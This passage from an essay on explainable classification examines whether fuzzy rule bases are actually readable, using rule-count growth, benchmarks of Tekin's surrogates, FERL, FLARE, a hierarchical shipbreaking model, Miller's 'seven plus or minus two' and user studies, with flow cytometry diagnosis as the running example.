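A rule base can match a classifier's decisions perfectly and still be useless to a physician because it is too long to read. ALPODS distinguished blood from marrow in the Marburg data with only five populations, but most rule bases are much larger. Much of the evidence that people can follow them is indirect.

### How fast rule bases grow

If a description can list each marker as "+" or "-" or leave it out, ten markers allow 3¹⁰ = 59,049 descriptions, and each additional marker triples that number. Flow cytometry samples typically have 10 to 30 measurements, according to Ultsch and colleagues, and thirty would allow about 206 trillion descriptions. FlowType starts from every combination, so it still had thousands of populations left after filtering.

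A grid with three labels per marker grows just as fast, and its overlapping labels also make a single case harder to understand. If "low", "medium" and "high" are triangles that cross at a membership degree of 0.5, nearly every value fits two of them to some extent. With ten markers and a rule in every cell, one event could fire 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules.

Hüllermeier blames the growth in the number of rules on the flat structure of ordinary rule bases, in which every rule leads straight from the inputs to the output. Each rule covers only a small, roughly rectangular region and can't exploit the fact that some variables are unrelated. Describing a complicated relationship therefore takes many rules, and their number grows exponentially, or almost exponentially, with the number of variables. Starting from clusters instead of a grid doesn't avoid this growth.

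Arranging rules in layers can greatly reduce the number needed. As an extreme example, suppose a cell is abnormal if an odd number of its ten markers are high. Changing any one marker changes the answer, so every rule must include all ten markers, and a flat rule base needs one rule for each of the 1,024 combinations of "low" and "high". A layered system could first check whether exactly one of the first two markers is high, then combine that result with the third marker, and so on. This takes nine steps with four rules each, or 36 rules.

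Real data are rarely so difficult. In the leukaemia test, one population was enough for 98% accuracy, and a flat rule base works well when a few regions contain all the relevant information. Hüllermeier's objection applies when accuracy depends on many variables in combination. Accurate rule bases then tend to be large, and their rules may have weights and interact in complicated ways, so the rule base can be hard to understand even if each rule is clear. Hüllermeier concludes that fuzzy models learned from data are no more interpretable than other models, and often less so. The same criticism applies to decision trees, which can need hundreds of nodes to be accurate.

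### Reading only some of the rules

The fuzzy surrogates in Tekin's benchmark averaged 175.8 rules, down from 329.8 before the program shortened the rules and removed duplicates. The crisp trees averaged 17.3 leaves, and each leaf amounts to one rule.

To understand one case, a reader needs only the fuzzy rules that fire, but an average of 27.1 fire per case. At 3.61 conditions each, these rules contain about 98 conditions in total. In a crisp tree, a case follows a single path with slightly more than four conditions.

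Tekin tried two ways of reducing this. The first uses only the strongest rule for each case. Its fidelity was 0.892, or 99% of the full rule base's, so the other rules seldom change the answer. They may still matter to a physician, because the strongest rule alone doesn't show when a competing rule was nearly as strong.

The second picks a small set of rules that covers 95% of cases. Fidelity was 0.873, and the median number of rules per dataset was four, with a range of 1 to 28. On at least one dataset, then, the shortened explanation was a single rule, which can name only one class, so it gave practically everyone the same answer, like the earlier rule "everyone is healthy".

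### Smaller and more accurate rule bases

Other researchers try to learn a compact rule base from the start. The fuzzy tree learner of Fumanal-Idocin and Fernandez-Peralta limits both the number of rules and their length. FERL, which Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) present in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, comes in several sizes and can decline to answer. The same researchers introduced FLARE in November 2026, in *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?*

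| | Fuzzy tree learner | FERL | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 10 | 30 | 42 |
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| Small version | 76.9 with 10 rules | 77.8 with 6 rules | 74.0 with 33 rules |
| Large version | None | 83.2 with 143 rules | 77.7 with up to 960 rules |
| CART | 81.8 with 40 rules | 79.8 with 175 rules | 73.5 |
| Random forest | Not tested | 86.6 | 77.8 |

The macro-F1 score gives rare classes the same weight as common ones. The datasets differ too, so the columns can't be compared.

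The fuzzy tree learner's rules average just over two conditions each, and its accuracy is about five points lower than CART's. Adding rules improved accuracy up to about 15 rules, but accuracy was lower at 30. Tuning the labels to the data raised average accuracy from 76.9% to 79.7%, though most of that gain came from one artificial dataset, where accuracy rose from 60% to 84%.

With six rules, FERL comes within two points of a CART tree with 175. This small version uses fixed curves for "low", "medium" and "high". The larger versions set their own cut-offs because the fixed labels don't scale to bigger trees. Going from 77.8% to 83.2% therefore adds 137 rules and gives up a vocabulary that an expert could have approved in advance. FIGS, a compact alternative to fuzzy rules, adds up the outputs of several small crisp trees and reached 80.6% with 28 leaves.

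FERL's ability to decline to name a single class may be as useful to a physician as its size. Suppose only the blood rule fires, and 90% of its training cases were blood. If it fires at 0.6, FERL gives 0.54 to blood, 0.06 to marrow and the remaining 0.40 to "unknown". Its answer includes every class whose share is within 0.40, the unknown share, of the highest class's. Marrow is 0.48 behind blood, so the answer is blood alone. If the rule fires at only 0.5, the shares are 0.45, 0.05 and 0.50. Marrow is now 0.40 behind, less than the unknown share, so the answer includes both. In tests, the large version named a single class in 74% of cases, and its answers, including those with several classes, contained the right class 92% of the time.

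FLARE gives each rule a number of points for or against each class, multiplies the points by the rule's firing strength and adds up the results. In the paper's example, the program predicts that a 27-year-old with a master's degree earns at most $50,000. The score starts at −1.13. It gains 1.79 because the person is "not in family", loses 0.73 for the postgraduate degree, and ends at 2.85 after several other rules. Another 28 rules that hardly apply contribute 0.47 together. Each line is easy to read, but readers have to add up the contributions to check the decision.

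The points matter a great deal. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez found that random rules with learned weights were more accurate than every published rule learner they tested that trains by gradual numerical adjustment. So a rule base can classify well even with random conditions, and a reader who sees the conditions without the points misses much of what decides the case. The small version of FLARE was also barely better than logistic regression, which scored 73.7 without rules. The paper acknowledges that it didn't measure whether people understand the rules.

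### A hierarchy of rules for ship inspectors

The Netherlands has 20 ship inspectors for the tens of thousands of ships that arrive each year. Its transport inspectorate wants to predict which ships are about to be scrapped, so that inspectors can contact the owners before the ships reach South Asian beaches, where many ships are broken up in hazardous conditions. Inspectors must be able to tell a company why they picked it. The inspectorate already had a random forest for these predictions. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* (2025) tries a layered set of fuzzy rules instead.

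The data contain 15 variables. With three labels each, a flat rule base would have 14,348,907 rules. The layered version has 507, in seven blocks:

1. Four blocks summarize related measurements as "propulsion power", "propulsion age", "carrying capacity" and "length".
2. Two blocks combine these, along with the ship's tonnage, into "propulsion" and "size".
3. The last block combines propulsion and size with the ship's age and type. It needs 243 of the 507 rules, because there are nine types and three labels for each of the other variables.

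Seven rules, one per block, describe each decision. People who knew the data designed the blocks, following the principle that a hierarchy is easier to understand only if its intermediate variables mean something to the reader.

These variables have meaningful names, but the rules don't always make sense. For one ship that the program classified correctly, a rule concludes that the length is "low" because the overall length is "large" and the length between perpendiculars is "medium". The next rule concludes that the size is "low" because the length is "low", the tonnage is "large" and the carrying capacity is "medium". An inspector could hardly give a shipping company that explanation. A genetic algorithm, which improves rules by trial and error, selected the conclusions to make the final predictions accurate, and nothing required "low" to mean small.

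ALPODS also works in layers, from markers to cell populations to a diagnosis. But its intermediate variables are percentages of cells, which a haematologist can check by other means, so someone would notice if "few" came to mean "many".

The shipbreaking study shortens the explanation by removing the variables that contributed least, according to their SHAP values. This leaves two rules for the same ship, which account for 85% of the decision according to the SHAP values. The removal also changes "size is low" in the final rule to "length is low", so the inspector reads a rule that the program doesn't contain.

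The predictions were also poor. The study translates the results into a typical year with 500 ships, of which 50 are scrapped:

| | Accuracy | Ships flagged | Scrapped ships found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layered fuzzy rules | 48.7% | 280 | 40 |
| Random forest | 94.5% | 36 | 29 |
| Decision tree with 8 rules | 90.5% | 33 | 17 |

The study suggests that the fuzzy rules may be worthwhile if the inspectors have time for 280 ships. However, picking 280 ships at random would find 28 of the 50 on average. The inspectors could also lower the random forest's threshold so that it flags more ships. Its area under the curve was 0.96, which implies that its 280 highest-scoring ships would include at least about 46 of the 50. The fuzzy rules scored 0.73, while the eight-rule tree, which is also readable, scored 0.85, so readability alone doesn't explain the fuzzy rules' weak result.

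The layered rules did have one practical advantage over a random forest, in that designers can find and edit a rule they think is wrong. For example, they might disagree with the rule that treated greater age as a sign that ships with one type of propulsion were less likely to be scrapped.

### Seven, plus or minus two

Several of these systems use a limit of about seven. ALPODS selects populations until 7 ± 2 remain, and Tekin allows at most seven variables. Ultsch and colleagues also judge other methods by a looser limit. They consider a result understandable only if it has 2 to 14 populations and its rules have 2 to 14 conditions.

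The number comes from George Miller's 1956 psychology paper *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*. In some of the experiments it discusses, people heard a tone and had to identify which of a fixed set it was. They began to make mistakes when the set had more than about six tones. In other experiments, people repeated a list of items from memory and managed about seven. Miller suspected that the similarity between the two numbers was a coincidence. Neither task involved understanding a rule, and a physician with the rules on a screen can reread them at any time.

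The length of an explanation depends on who reads it, because memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which Miller called "chunks", and practice makes these units larger. One psychologist learned to translate strings of zeros and ones into larger groups and could then repeat 40 digits. Similarly, "SS+, CD33+, CD13-" may be three items to an engineer, while "myeloid progenitor cells" is one item to a haematologist.

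The fuzzy system's advantage also depends on how researchers count chunks. Tekin counts a fuzzy condition as one chunk and a numerical threshold as two, so the average rule has 3.6 chunks in the fuzzy system and 8.6 in the tree. If a threshold also counted as one, the figures would be 3.6 and 4.3, and most of the advantage would disappear. Tekin acknowledges that counting thresholds double is an assumption.

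The limits give odd results as a test of understandability. Fourteen rules with 14 conditions each, 196 conditions in total, would pass. The leukaemia explanation would fail as trivial because it has only one population, yet "many blast cells" is probably the easiest explanation in the paper for a haematologist to understand.

### What people can do with the rules

Only tests with people can show whether a format is understandable, and these tests can measure different things. Someone may like an explanation but misread it, or understand every rule and still be unable to predict the program's answer. Even a correct prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision about the patient.

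In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues measured how accurately, quickly and confidently inexperienced users solved the same kinds of problem with decision tables, decision trees and two types of written rule. Users did best on all three measures with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the class for each, and also found them the easiest to work with. Tekin nevertheless cites the study as evidence that non-experts prefer rules.

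None of the models in that study were fuzzy, so its users never had to weigh one partly satisfied rule against another. Designers of fuzzy systems could still borrow the format. Two populations with three labels each make nine combinations, which fit in a three-by-three table. Five populations with two labels each make 32, which are harder to take in.

For *What makes classification trees comprehensible* (2016), Piltaver and colleagues asked 69 people 98 questions about decision trees. How far down the tree people had to go to find the answer affected their performance most, more than the size of the whole tree. This supports judging a rule base by how much a person must read for one case. By that standard, the shipbreaking rules are demanding, because the seven rules for one ship contain 21 conditions, whereas a person using the decision tree never has to read more than three.

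In *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations*, Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues (2022) tested fuzzy explanations in two experiments, comparing counterfactuals in words with counterfactuals in numbers. For the blood-or-marrow question, a counterfactual in words might be "it would be marrow if thrombocyte aggregates were few", and one in numbers might be "it would be marrow if thrombocyte aggregates were below 2.53%". Participants judged how informative, relevant and readable the explanations were, and their judgements correlated well with a complexity score that a program can calculate. Designers could use such a score to discard clumsy explanations before users see them. But participants only gave their opinion of the explanations, so the experiments don't show whether they could have predicted what the classifier would do. Only about one in five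 papers on counterfactual explanations includes a user test of any kind.

Earlier studies by the Dutch inspectorate found that its staff leaned towards simple written explanations with simplified charts. *Evaluating the interpretability of a hierarchical fuzzy rule-based model for shipbreaking* didn't test its rules on inspectors, and it acknowledges that interpretability is very hard to measure without such tests.

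The cytometry experts used the plots to recognize and name the populations that ALPODS had found. This is harder than stating a preference, and it is good evidence that they understood the parts of the explanation. Ultsch and colleagues don't report asking them to predict how the program would classify a sample, which would test whether they understood how the parts fit together. An easy way to do this would be to give a haematologist the rules and the percentages for 20 samples and ask whether the program would classify each as "blood" or "marrow". If both sets of words can be true of the same sample, as in the earlier example, even a reader who understands all of them might have to guess.

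### Would the rules improve decisions?

Ultsch and colleagues don't report comparing physicians' diagnoses with and without the rules. The blood-or-marrow task would also have been a poor choice for such a comparison. They describe it in one place as a challenge for experts, but in their discussion they call it manageable without AI and therefore suitable as a proof of concept, because people can check the answers. If experts already get nearly every sample right, an explanation can't improve their diagnoses much.

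FlowXAI's lymphoma diagnoses would be a better test. One group of physicians could see only the usual data, a second the data and the program's diagnosis, and a third the data, the diagnosis and the rules. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the effect of the rules, because the difference between the first and third would also include the effect of having a second opinion.

The most important cases to test are those where the program is wrong, but they are scarce. Suppose that physicians reject half of the wrong diagnoses without the rules and 70% with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, a trial would need each group to judge about 90 wrong diagnoses. Nearly 6% of FlowXAI's confident diagnoses are wrong, so each group would have to judge about 1,600 ordinary confident diagnoses to see that many errors. Researchers could make the trial smaller by adding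 errors, but physicians might then notice the higher error rate and trust the program less than they would in practice.

A trial should also count how often physicians accept a wrong diagnosis because of the rules. For example, FlowXAI classifies some follicular lymphomas as normal with high confidence. If such a patient's blood contains hardly any lymphoma cells, the explanation "few abnormal B cells" would be true, clear and easy to confirm in a plot, but it could reassure a physician who would otherwise have ordered a biopsy.
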